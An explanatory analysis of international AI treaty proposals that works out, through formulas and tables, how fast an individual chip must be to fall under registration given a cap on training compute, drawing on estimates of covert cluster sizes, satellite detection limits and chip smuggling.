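# Deriving a per-chip coverage threshold from a treaty cap on training compute

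## What a training cap says, and why it needs a line between chips

A training compute cap limits how much arithmetic a developer may use to train one AI model. Several research groups have proposed an international treaty that would impose such a cap on companies and states, but none is in force. The closest legal measures set an amount of training compute above which developers owe extra duties, without prohibiting training beyond it. The EU AI Act does this, as did a 2023 US executive order that the next administration rescinded.

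The main reason to cap compute is that people can count it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would rather limit a model's capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training, so they use compute as a proxy. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, compares large amounts of compute to enriched uranium because both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce, whereas anyone can copy software for almost nothing. Arms control has a precedent for a simple numerical cap in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

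### FLOP, FLOP/s and the size of a chip

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of the kind of number that computers use for fractions and very large values. FLOP measures the number of operations done and FLOP/s the rate at which a chip does them, like distance and speed. Many writers spell the rate "FLOPS", so it is worth checking which one a proposal means.

A developer can estimate the total for a language model before training starts. The model consists of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and it learns from tokens, the word fragments into which the developer splits the training text. Running one token through the model takes about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four operations more. So, roughly:

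training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from 2024 with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters count in the formula. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, that comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, in line with the 3 × 10²⁴ that Scher and colleagues give.

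The formula covers the first and usually largest stage of training. Developers then train the model further, for instance to follow instructions or to solve problems by trial and error, and treaty drafters have to decide whether this counts toward the cap. Scher and colleagues count any process that optimizes the model's parameters, and set a separate, lower cap on further training of existing models.

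Chip capacity is usually measured against the H100, a data-centre chip that NVIDIA introduced in 2022. It can do 990 trillion operations per second (990 TFLOP/s) on 16-bit numbers, and any set of chips with that combined speed is one H100-equivalent. At its full rated speed, which no real training run sustains, a single H100 would need about 32 years to do 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,200 years to train Llama 3.1 405B, so developers use thousands of them together.

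A speed in FLOP/s means little without the number format, because an H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and the less precise 8-bit format is often good enough for training. Total Processing Performance (TPP), a measure from US export controls, accounts for this by multiplying speed in TFLOP/s by bit length. At 16 bits, an H100 has a TPP of 990 × 16 = 15,840. The 8-bit figure is nearly the same, because the doubled speed and the halved length cancel. (Scher and colleagues give 989 TFLOP/s and 15,824; the difference is rounding.) Vendors also advertise higher speeds for calculations in which half the numbers are zeros, but TPP excludes those speeds.

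A count of total operations does not adjust for bit length. Scher and colleagues' draft rule counts an 8-bit operation as one full operation, so a chip working in 8-bit numbers approaches the cap about twice as fast as its 16-bit rating suggests.

### Three kinds of limit

A drafter can use these units to write three kinds of limit. A training cap, written C in later formulas, is the largest number of FLOP the treaty allows for training one model. A cluster threshold is a combined speed, in FLOP/s or H100-equivalents, above which the owner of a set of chips must register them, whatever the chips are doing. A line between individual chips determines which ones anyone has to register, track or inspect.

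A cap on operations and a limit on hardware are not interchangeable. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), which asks how far limits on compute would slow research on better algorithms, treats "FLOP caps" and "hardware caps" separately and points out that researchers with limited hardware could run it for longer. (Its FLOP caps are budgets for an actor over a period, such as a year, not limits on a single model.) A treaty meant to limit total operations therefore has to account for both hardware and time.

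A training cap sets only a total, but checking another state's compliance also requires a line between chips, which gets far less attention. When a developer declares a run, inspectors can examine the code and data and count the compute used. An undeclared run comes with no such record, so the verifier has to reason from the hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how this would work. Inspectors locate the chips, set aside facilities that could not support a large run, and check what the remaining ones are doing. The operator then has to show that there are too few unexplained chip-hours for a violation.

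Suppose a hall contains 1,000 H100s. At full rated speed they could do about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in thirty days. Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, the operator has to account for a little over 60 percent of the chip-hours so that the rest are too few for a prohibited run. Now suppose the hall also contains 10,000 graphics cards, each a tenth as fast as an H100, which the treaty's list of chips does not include. At rated speed they add another 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the accounting omits all of it. That omission does no harm if the cards are no use for training, as may be the case, but someone has to establish this before the treaty leaves them off the list.

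A cluster threshold also needs a line between chips. Scher and colleagues would require any set of chips above 16 H100-equivalents, about 15,840 TFLOP/s, to sit in a declared facility open to inspection. Chips belong to the same cluster if they share a site, if the links between machines exceed 25 gigabits per second in total, or if their owner networks them to work on a job together. The draft's examples include three eight-chip H100 servers in one building, a group of 32 of Google's own AI chips, and every supercomputer. But an office block with 1,600 desktop computers, each with a 10 TFLOP/s graphics processor, also has slightly more than 16 H100-equivalents on one site. Read literally, the definition might well cover it. Scher and colleagues plainly do not want that, since part of their case for the number 16 is that hobbyists and consumers would hardly notice it. To keep the office out,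 the treaty has to exclude some chips as too weak to matter.

The same draft has inspectors follow every new AI chip from fabrication through packaging and sale to installation, while leaving member states free to sell other advanced chips to one another. A chip on a production line does not yet belong to any cluster, so factory inspectors need a rule that applies to the chip alone, as do customs officers checking a shipment.

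### The published proposals

*Taking control* (2023) recommended a worldwide ban on AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, which it described as around the size of ChatGPT. Scher and colleagues chose the same cap two years later, although by their count 50 to 100 existing models had already passed it by mid-2025. They set it below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous, partly to leave a margin for more efficient algorithms.

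*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals for international agreements and finds numerical thresholds in four: the draft by Scher and colleagues, Aguirre's proposal, *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025), and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025). The figures below for *A Narrow Path* come from *How to Catch a GPU*.

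| Proposal | Prohibited above | Monitored, licensed or reported above | Limits on speed | Speed in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | Clusters above 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s only in monitored facilities | 16 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP (see below) | none listed | 10²⁰ FLOP/s of cluster capacity, as an example | about 100,000 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Prohibited above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, licensed above 10¹⁷ | about 10,000 and 100 |
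| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Prohibited above 10²⁰ FLOP/s, reported above 10¹⁸ | about 100,000 and 1,000 |

When it discusses thresholds, the paper by Al Ramiah and colleagues gives 10²⁵ FLOP and 10²⁰ FLOP/s as figures that regulatory proposals often cite, and crossing them triggers closer scrutiny. Koopmanschap and Barten, however, list the 10²⁵ FLOP figure as a strict limit. Koopmanschap is an author of both papers, so the group may well have meant it that way, but a drafter should not treat the figure as a worked-out choice.

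The highest cap is a thousand times the lowest. Llama 3.1 405B would be at 38 times the lowest cap and about 4 percent of the highest. The rest of the derivation depends on which cap is chosen, because a cap a thousand times higher leaves room to ignore much weaker chips, or much larger groups of them.

The speed limits vary even more, and they do not all measure the same thing. Scher and colleagues limit how much hardware may sit together unmonitored. Aguirre limits how fast a model may compute its outputs, which is a rule about running a model, not about who must register a building full of chips. His cap on total compute is also broader than a training cap, since it covers all the compute that goes into an output. He equates 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, very roughly, with 1,000 H100s or 100 of NVIDIA's newer B200s, a ratio of ten to one. In 16-bit arithmetic a B200 is worth only a little over two H100s,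 so he presumably counted the B200 in a 4-bit format. If a treaty did not specify the format, two inspectors could calculate figures for the same hall that differ several-fold.

Of the four, the draft by Scher and colleagues explains its cluster threshold in most detail. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Sixteen would also need about two years to reach the 10²⁴ cap. A lower threshold would be harder to enforce, although the draft allows that it might have to come down to 8. These reasons concern the size of a cluster and don't settle how weak a chip can be and still count towards one.

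### The missing line

Scher and colleagues' draft defines AI chips as those designed primarily for AI, adds that the term may include other hardware that people can effectively repurpose, and leaves the precise definition to an annex. In their notes, they concede that no clear line separates AI chips from the rest, and they prefer to rely on the total speed of a cluster. They later mention a per-chip figure briefly, saying that member states should make a reasonable effort to monitor sales above 1 H100-equivalent in case private buyers assemble a cluster from loose chips. They do not require every such sale to be registered, because they expect few of these chips to be unaccounted for once inspectors have catalogued the clusters. This reasoning applies to chips as fast as an H100 and does not help with chips half or a tenth as fast.

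Al Ramiah and colleagues propose defining a high-performance AI chip as the first step in building a global chip registry. They suggest setting the level with standard performance benchmarks and a working group of technical agencies and chip-producing countries, but give no number. Aguirre relies on the existing gap between AI hardware and consumer hardware, which he thinks is large enough that most computer buyers would not notice the rules. He also expects the gap to close as faster hardware brings smaller clusters, and eventually single chips, within the limits.

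Scher and Thiergart address this question in an appendix on what compute a verifier needs to monitor. For simplicity, they borrow the US export-control definition, which considers a chip's total performance, its performance density (speed relative to the area of silicon) and whether the maker markets it for data centres. They note that the US government had to revise these criteria, and they leave a full analysis of which chips should count to future work. The definition is a reasonable placeholder, but export controls exist to keep the best chips from particular buyers, and a definition built for that purpose may not suit a treaty. For example, the way a company markets a chip is useful to a licensing office but has no bearing on how many of those chips it would take to exceed a cap.

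As late as July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten still treated the matter as open. They write that an agreement must specify which types of chip to track, but they limit their own study to specialised AI accelerators and leave for further research whether consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors could also produce a violation. They argue that monitoring of known chips should hold up even as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, provided the rules cover only AI accelerators, because older and general-purpose chips lack built-in security features. If weaker chips turn out to matter, that argument needs to be redone.

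One way to fill the gap is to work backward from the cap. The per-chip coverage threshold, p*, is the lowest chip speed at which the largest cluster a state could keep undetected would reach C if it trained for as long as a run could stay undetected. Chips at or above p* are covered chips, which owners must register and open to monitoring, and the treaty can exempt slower ones. A line above p* would exempt chips fast enough to break the cap in secret. A line far below p* would cover computers in ordinary homes and offices. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

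## The formula for the threshold, with a worked example

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, did most of the calculation behind p*, but for a different purpose. The paper proposes that inspectors pick chips at random and examine the records stored on each one for traces of a prohibited training run. A run on a few chips is harder to catch this way than a run on many, so Shavit needed to know the smallest number of chips that could do the job:

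minimum number of chips = H / (a × T)

Here H is the size of the run in FLOP, a is the number of operations one chip can do in a day, and T is the length of the run in days. Shavit puts an H100 at 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ per day. One of the paper's examples is a projected trillion-parameter model that would take 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. A single H100 would need 1.47 million days to train it, so about 4,030 H100s could do it in a year.

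That figure assumes that every chip works at its full rated speed all year and that the work divides perfectly among them. Shavit chose this assumption because it gives the fewest chips, which is the hardest case for inspectors. In a real cluster, chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. Utilization, U, is the share of rated speed that goes into training inside one well-connected cluster. More is lost if the links between chips are poor or the chips are spread across several sites. Distribution efficiency, η (eta), is the share that remains after this second loss. With a utilization of 0.4 and no loss from distribution, the number of H100s needed rises from Shavit's 4,030 to about 10,000.

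### Solving for the speed of a chip

Shavit starts from a known chip and asks how many a violator would need. To find p*, a drafter takes the number of chips as given and solves for their speed. With the two losses included, that gives

p* = C / (N × T × U × η)

where

- C is the training cap, in FLOP;
- N is the covert cluster size, the largest number of uncovered chips a state could use for one run without detection;
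- T is the longest time such a run could last, in seconds;
- U is utilization, between 0 and 1;
- η is distribution efficiency, also between 0 and 1.

The denominator is the chip time left after subtracting time lost to waiting and slow links. Dividing the cap by this time gives the speed, in FLOP/s, that each chip would need to reach the cap.

A treaty can leave out chips slower than p* because N of them, running for the whole of T, would still fall short of C. N is by definition the largest number of chips that would escape notice, so the exemption only works if someone is still looking for very large collections of exempt chips. If inspectors ignored a warehouse of half a million weak processors because each one was exempt, a state could use more than N without being noticed.

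The threshold p* depends on N and T only through their product. Ten thousand chips for a year, 20,000 for six months and 5,000 for two years all supply 10,000 chip-years, so they give the same p*. In Shavit's inspection scheme, by contrast, using fewer chips for longer raises a violator's chance of evading detection by less than 5 percent, because a longer run also gives inspectors more rounds in which to sample each chip. Nobody samples uncovered chips, so each extra month adds a full month of compute without adding inspections.

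The right input is the largest product of N and T that a state could actually achieve. Multiplying the worst case for N by the worst case for T may give a much larger number, because a large site probably attracts attention sooner than a small one. If a state could hide 10,000 chips for a year but 100,000 for only a month, the larger cluster would supply about 8,300 chip-years, less than the 10,000 from the smaller one.

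### A base case

Take 10,000 chips, one year, a utilization of 0.4 and no loss from distribution (η = 1). Koopmanschap and Barten put the smallest site that satellite images reliably reveal at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, which is where the number of chips comes from. The other values are round figures to start from. A year has 31,536,000 seconds, or about 3.15 × 10⁷, so the cluster supplies

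10,000 × 3.15 × 10⁷ × 0.4 × 1 = 1.26 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds at full speed.

Dividing a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP by that gives 7.9 × 10¹² FLOP/s, or 7.9 TFLOP/s. Multiplying by 16 bits gives a TPP of 127. The table gives the results for higher caps and for clusters one-tenth and ten times the size.

| Training cap (FLOP) | p* with 1,000 chips (TFLOP/s) | p* with 10,000 chips (TFLOP/s) | p* with 100,000 chips (TFLOP/s) | TPP, 10,000 chips | In H100s, 10,000 chips |
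|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 79 | 7.9 | 0.79 | 127 | 0.008 |
| 10²⁵ | 793 | 79 | 7.9 | 1,270 | 0.08 |
| 10²⁶ | 7,930 | 793 | 79 | 12,700 | 0.8 |
| 10²⁷ | 79,300 | 7,930 | 793 | 127,000 | 8 |

At 10²⁴ FLOP, the cap that Scher and colleagues propose, the per-chip threshold is below the 10 TFLOP/s of an ordinary office desktop's graphics processor. At 10²⁶ FLOP, it is four-fifths of an H100's throughput, and the treaty could ignore everything except high-end data-centre AI chips. At least on these inputs, the choice of cap therefore determines whether the treaty covers a specialised industrial product or computers in general.

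The result for 10²⁴ FLOP is low because a few modern AI chips can do that much computation in a year, so dividing it among 10,000 chips leaves very little for each. At 40 percent utilization, 80 H100s would reach the cap in a year, and 10,000 chips at 7.9 TFLOP/s have the same combined speed as those 80 H100s.

The table's values are reliable to one significant figure at most. Shavit's scheme guarantees catching only training runs at least twice the permitted size. He defends this on the ground that a model's error falls at best logarithmically as training compute grows. If he is right, a run less than twice the permitted size may not matter much, and a treaty drafter could tolerate a factor-of-two error in p*, though hardly a factor-of-ten error.

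A drafter who distrusts any estimate of U and η can set both to 1, as Shavit did. For the 10²⁴ cap, this lowers the threshold from 7.9 to 3.2 TFLOP/s. This is the cautious choice, but it brings more ordinary hardware into the registry.

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, an 8-bit operation counts in full, so p has to be the chip's speed in whatever number format the run would use. The TPP figures in the table assume 16-bit training. If a violator could train in 8-bit numbers, a chip would need 7.9 trillion 8-bit operations per second to reach the 10²⁴ cap. That gives a TPP of 7.9 × 8 = 63, half the figure in the table. For a chip with no faster 8-bit mode, the table's figure of 127 still applies. A treaty that states its threshold in TPP without specifying the number format could set it twice as high as is safe.

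### When the answer is faster than any chip

With a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, the base case gives a threshold p* of 7,930 TFLOP/s, the speed of eight H100s. A B200 is as fast as a little over two H100s. If p* exceeds the speed of the fastest chip made, 10,000 chips of any kind could not reach the cap in a year. On those assumptions, the treaty could prevent a secret violation by finding and inspecting sites with more than 10,000 chips, without a registry of individual chips.

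That conclusion depends on how many chips the state can hide and how fast current chips are. If the state could hide 100,000 chips, the threshold for the same cap would drop to 793 TFLOP/s, and both the H100 and the B200 would exceed it. Chips also get faster with each generation, so a dozen products may exceed a threshold in some years that none reaches today, even if the treaty doesn't change. A sensible drafter would still include the threshold in the treaty and have it take effect when the first chip exceeds it. There may also be reasons to register chips that are unrelated to p*, such as keeping the number of unaccounted-for chips small.

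### From a chip line back to a cap

Sometimes the chip line comes first. A treaty may borrow a definition from another law, or negotiators may refuse to cover anything that people buy for their homes. The formula then gives the lowest cap that the line can support:

lowest enforceable cap = p × N × T × U × η

where p is the speed of the fastest exempt chip. In the base case, every TFLOP/s allowed to an exempt chip adds 1.26 × 10²³ FLOP to the run that could stay hidden, and every point of TPP adds 7.9 × 10²¹.

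Scher and colleagues would have states monitor chip sales above 1 H100-equivalent. Ten thousand chips just below that speed could do about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, roughly 125 times the draft's cap. The same number of chips half as fast as an H100 could do 6 × 10²⁵. This does not invalidate the draft, which never presents the sales figure as a line below which chips are safe. But a treaty that used 1 H100-equivalent as its per-chip threshold could not be relied on to verify a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

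Shavit also writes that chips outside the monitoring system set "an implicit lower bound" on the size of run that inspectors can reliably detect, but doesn't give a number. Shavit names two sources of such chips. Makers have already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips without the security features that the scheme requires, and governments may be unable to retrofit or even find them. A violator could also train, less efficiently, on chips not designed for AI.

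The paper also suggests exempting some chips of the monitored types for teaching and small-scale research. These fast chips must also be included in the sum. A government that pooled 1,000 exempt H100s for a year, at the same 40 percent utilization, would have 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twelve times the 10²⁴ cap. Exempting university chips may therefore matter more than exempting a great many desktop computers.

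Two sources give reasons to worry less about the floor. Shavit expects older chips to matter less as newer ones improve, and thinks the largest runs, which produce the models with the newest capabilities, will probably still need hardware that governments can monitor. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which discusses treaty uses for security features built into chips, similarly argues that governance only has to keep up with the most advanced models of the day, since better algorithms usually help the developers with the most compute too. The paper also considers it unlikely that anyone will ever train such models across large numbers of home computers. If that is right, governments could concentrate on data centres.

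Both arguments are about the frontier, but a fixed treaty cap does not change as the frontier advances. An old chip takes as long to do 10²⁴ FLOP as it did when it was new, however much faster its successors are. The claim about home computers concerns models that are very powerful relative to the state of the art at the time. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP is already small by that standard, so the claim is less reassuring under the lowest cap than under the highest. It might still hold there, because slow connections hurt small runs too, but showing this would require evidence about η.

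Low caps are harder to verify even on chips that inspectors can see. Shavit calculates that, for an owner with 100,000 chips, about 60 inspections a year would give a 90 percent chance of catching a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The same chance of catching a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, would require 24,300 inspections a year.

If a dangerous system takes little enough compute to train, no per-chip threshold helps. When MIRI, the research institute where Scher and colleagues work, explained its choice of thresholds online, one reader replied that a dangerous system might take only 10²⁰ FLOP, about 27 hours on a single H100. In the base case, p* would then be 0.0008 TFLOP/s, low enough to cover practically every phone and laptop. The reader concluded that a plan must not depend on such a limit, which seems right.

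### What the published proposals imply

Several proposals pair a cap on total operations with a limit on speed. Dividing the cap by the speed limit gives the time that hardware running at that limit would take to reach the cap. This calculation assumes someone who obeys the hardware rules, whereas the base case concerns a state that secretly breaks them.

| Proposal | Cap (FLOP) | Speed limit (FLOP/s) | Time at full rated speed | Time at 40 percent |
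|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 730 days | 5 years |
| Miotti and colleagues, prohibited level | 10²⁷ | 10¹⁹ | 3.2 years | 7.9 years |
| Miotti and colleagues, licensed level | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁷ | 3.2 years | 7.9 years |
| Aguirre, prohibited level | 10²⁷ | 10²⁰ | 116 days | 289 days |
| Aguirre, reported level | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁸ | 116 days | 289 days |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | 10²⁰ | 28 hours | 3 days |

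The first row matches the two years in Scher and colleagues' notes. They assume 8-bit numbers and 50 percent utilization, which is equivalent to full speed in 16-bit. At 40 percent utilization, the run would take five years in 16-bit or two and a half in 8-bit. MIRI calls a 730-day run unprecedentedly long and says that someone might detect it. It also concedes that a cluster of 16 H100s is probably too small to monitor reliably, so the protection comes mostly from the length of the run.

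The chip threshold protects the draft's other caps less well. Sixteen H100s would reach the draft's reporting level of 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days, which Scher and colleagues accept because they consider models of that size harmless. But the draft also prohibits more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on existing models, and 16 H100s running at the same speed would reach that in 73 days. A ten-week run is not unusual, and the owner would not have to declare the hardware. In the base case, the formula for p* gives 0.79 TFLOP/s for a cap of 10²³ FLOP. To protect this second cap as well, a drafter would have to cover chips a tenth as fast as the first cap requires, and I doubt anyone would attempt it.

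In "How to not build AGI", the chapter of *Keep the Future Human* that sets out the limits, Aguirre's speed limit applies to running a model. The 116 days is therefore only arithmetic, and Aguirre never states it as a run length. If a drafter reused the speed limit as a cluster limit, a cluster within it could break the cap in an ordinary training run, because developers already run large clusters for months at a time. With the figures from Al Ramiah and colleagues, a cluster at 10²⁰ FLOP/s would pass the cap of 10²⁵ FLOP even sooner, in little more than a day, so the speed limit adds almost nothing to the cap. They quote both numbers as common examples, so they probably never meant them to be used together.

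For proposals with two levels, it is more informative to compare the prohibited total with the speed at which oversight begins. Under the limits that Koopmanschap and Barten list for Miotti and colleagues, a cluster just below the licensing level of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would need 317 years at full speed to reach the prohibited 10²⁷ FLOP. Aguirre's numbers give 32 years, and the figure for Scher and colleagues is still two years because their draft has a single speed limit. The margin between what an unlicensed owner can do and what the treaty forbids is therefore very large under a high cap and very small under the 10²⁴ cap.

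### One test for each kind of chip

The formula's main weakness is that it treats N, U and η as fixed numbers that a drafter can look up before choosing p, although all three depend on the kind of chip.

The 10,000 in the base case illustrates the problem, because Koopmanschap and Barten derive it from the power and cooling that a site needs and then express it in H100-equivalents. A site with the same power supply could hold far more than 10,000 chips if each drew less electricity. If a site is detected by its power use, the relevant property of a chip is how many operations it does per unit of energy, rather than its speed alone. Ten megawatts of H100s could do 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year at 40 percent utilization. Chips up to about 125 times less energy-efficient would still reach 10²⁴ FLOP on the same supply, whatever their individual speed.

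Weaker chips also tend to have slower links and less memory, which lowers η, and splitting a run among more of them lowers it further. Shavit describes specialised data-centre chips as effectively necessary for the largest runs unless the developer accepts a large loss of efficiency. So a slower kind of chip may allow a larger N but reduce η, and there is no general rule for which effect is larger.

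The way around this is to run the calculation once for each class of chip, with values of N, U and η that suit the class. For each, the drafter multiplies out

total = p × N × T × U × η

and compares it with the cap. The threshold p* is then the speed of the slowest class whose total reaches C. The figures below are invented to show the method, with a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP and a run of one year.

| Class of chip | Speed (TFLOP/s) | N | U | η | Total (FLOP) | Reaches 10²⁴? |
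|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent data-centre AI chip | 300 | 10,000 | 0.4 | 1 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Consumer graphics card | 80 | 30,000 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 6.8 × 10²³ | No |
| Old data-centre AI chip | 30 | 10,000 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Office desktop | 10 | 50,000 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 3.2 × 10²² | No |

The single division in the base case gave a threshold of 7.9 TFLOP/s, which would have covered all four classes. The separate tests give 30 TFLOP/s and exclude the desktops, even though the table allows five times as many of them. Most of the difference comes from η, which is also the input a drafter is likely to know least about for consumer hardware.

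In the table, the graphics card is faster than the old data-centre chip but fails the test, because its poor connections reduce its total by more than its speed raises it. This awkward result could well turn up in practice. A line at 30 TFLOP/s therefore covers graphics cards that could not have broken the cap. The drafter can accept this to keep the rule simple, or exempt the cards by adding a second criterion, such as the speed of a chip's links. The second option burdens consumers less, but it depends on an estimate of η that may not last. If better training methods raised η for the cards from 0.03 to 0.05, their total would pass 10²⁴ and the drafter would have to remove the exemption.

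Testing one class at a time can also miss a run that combines several. Two exempt classes that could each supply 60 percent of the cap would pass separately but might exceed it together, depending on how much efficiency is lost by mixing them. In the example, the graphics cards and desktops add up to 7.1 × 10²³ FLOP, so a treaty could exempt both, but with little room to spare. Shavit points out that a government could also make several firms contribute chips to one shared run, and suggests that an international verifier treat all owners as one. So the N used to calculate p* has to include every exempt chip a state could bring together, whoever owns it.

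## How large an undetected cluster to assume

The base case set N, the covert cluster size, at 10,000 chips. The size of an undetected cluster is unknown, so a drafter can only bound it by estimating how much computing one site can hold before outsiders notice, how many chips are missing from the records, and how many small sites could share a training run. These estimates range from about 10,000 to about a million H100-equivalents, which is enough to change p* by a factor of a hundred.

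### What one site can hold

A data centre turns almost all the electricity it draws into heat, and the equipment that removes this heat makes the building recognisable from above. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how this equipment changes with the size of the site. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat. It needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts, but its computers fit in roughly 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones, so an array of towers beside a small building stands out. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and at 100, nothing on the outside is distinctive.

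The 10-megawatt limit also has some empirical support from a classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognise data centres. It found every site in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the true limit could be as low as about 3.2 megawatts. A search also needs a low false-positive rate, because a classifier that flags many ordinary buildings would give inspectors too many places to visit.

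Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the evidence for their figure is thin. It rests on a single analysis from public research, which shows that detection at 10 megawatts is possible but doesn't establish the smallest site that anyone could find. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller ones.

Electricity records point to a similar limit, if the utilities cooperate. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to visit them all. Above 0.1 megawatts the estimate rises to between 10,000 and 30,000, and those are only the buildings that people already label as data centres. Ordinary commercial customers with a load that size number in the millions. (The data-centre counts predate much of the recent building boom, so the list above 10 megawatts is probably longer now.)

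All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state is trying to hide it, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out undetected facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think 100,000 would be difficult. They call this range very uncertain. A cautious drafter would still use its upper end, which lowers p* from 7.9 to 0.79 TFLOP/s under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

Public catalogues can't yet be relied on to include smaller sites. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has used permits, company documents and satellite images to map large AI data centres. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the sites it has identified house 15 percent of the world's frontier AI chips. Epoch set out to find only the largest sites, so a broader search would do better. But 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch's warning that some data centres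 are too obscure to appear in any news report or database, and that those under 100 megawatts, which is ten times the satellite limit, could add up to a significant amount of computing.

### Chips missing from the records

No cluster can contain more chips than its owner has acquired, so sales records give another upper bound on its size. Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch's data on 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which Epoch could trace 15.7 million to a company. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch attributes 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to other owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work would trace much of this remainder and leave about a million chips unexplained, which they treat as a rough ceiling on the largest hidden cluster.

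These "chips" are probably H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) credits Google with about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. The remainder could therefore be a million H100s or several million older chips. Epoch AI also bases the unit on 8-bit speed, using 16-bit speed for chips with no 8-bit mode. Those chips count for half as much as they would in a 16-bit comparison, so Epoch's figures understate older hardware, which is what a low threshold mostly affects.

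Epoch AI has not broken down the 3.36 million chips with "other" owners, but most of these chips are not hidden. Epoch says the owners include smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, businesses that buy their own hardware, and national laboratories. One of them, the American cloud company CoreWeave, runs 850 megawatts of data centres, 85 times the satellite limit. A treaty that required owners to declare their chips would account for most of the category within months.

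The figure of a million is also within the error of the data. Epoch AI (2026) reports in its list of changes that in April 2026 it found it had failed to subtract one company's chips from the "other" category, which had added about a million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent of the total. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* also gives intervals spanning about a factor of two for most of its estimates. A residue of 5 percent is hard to interpret when the quantities on both sides of the subtraction are that uncertain.

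The stock has also grown since. In August 2026, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues still gave Epoch's total as about 20 million chips in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, but they may have used the figure for the end of 2025. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* reports 17.1 million H100-equivalents from Stanford's AI Index for early 2026. According to the newest entries in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, from November 2026, total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, 20 million at the end of 2025 would become about 52 million a year later. Even if no one gets better at hiding chips and the unexplained share stays at 5 percent, the unexplained stock would rise from 1 million to 2.6 million.

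#### What smuggling shows

Smuggling under export controls is real-world evidence of how many chips can escape the records. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two calculations. One adds up the cases in indictments and press investigations, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then discounts for false or overstated allegations and scales up for smuggling that nobody noticed. The other multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by the volume each handles. Their medians are about 530,000 and 700,000, respectively.

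The largest unresolved gap on Epoch's list concerns a cloud company that journalists reported had imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA chips. NVIDIA counted about 86,000 at the company's sites. Epoch treats the difference as an unproven allegation and allows that none of those chips may have reached China, but a discrepancy of 50,000 chips at one customer is five times the N of the base case. Trade statistics are also consistent with diversion to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

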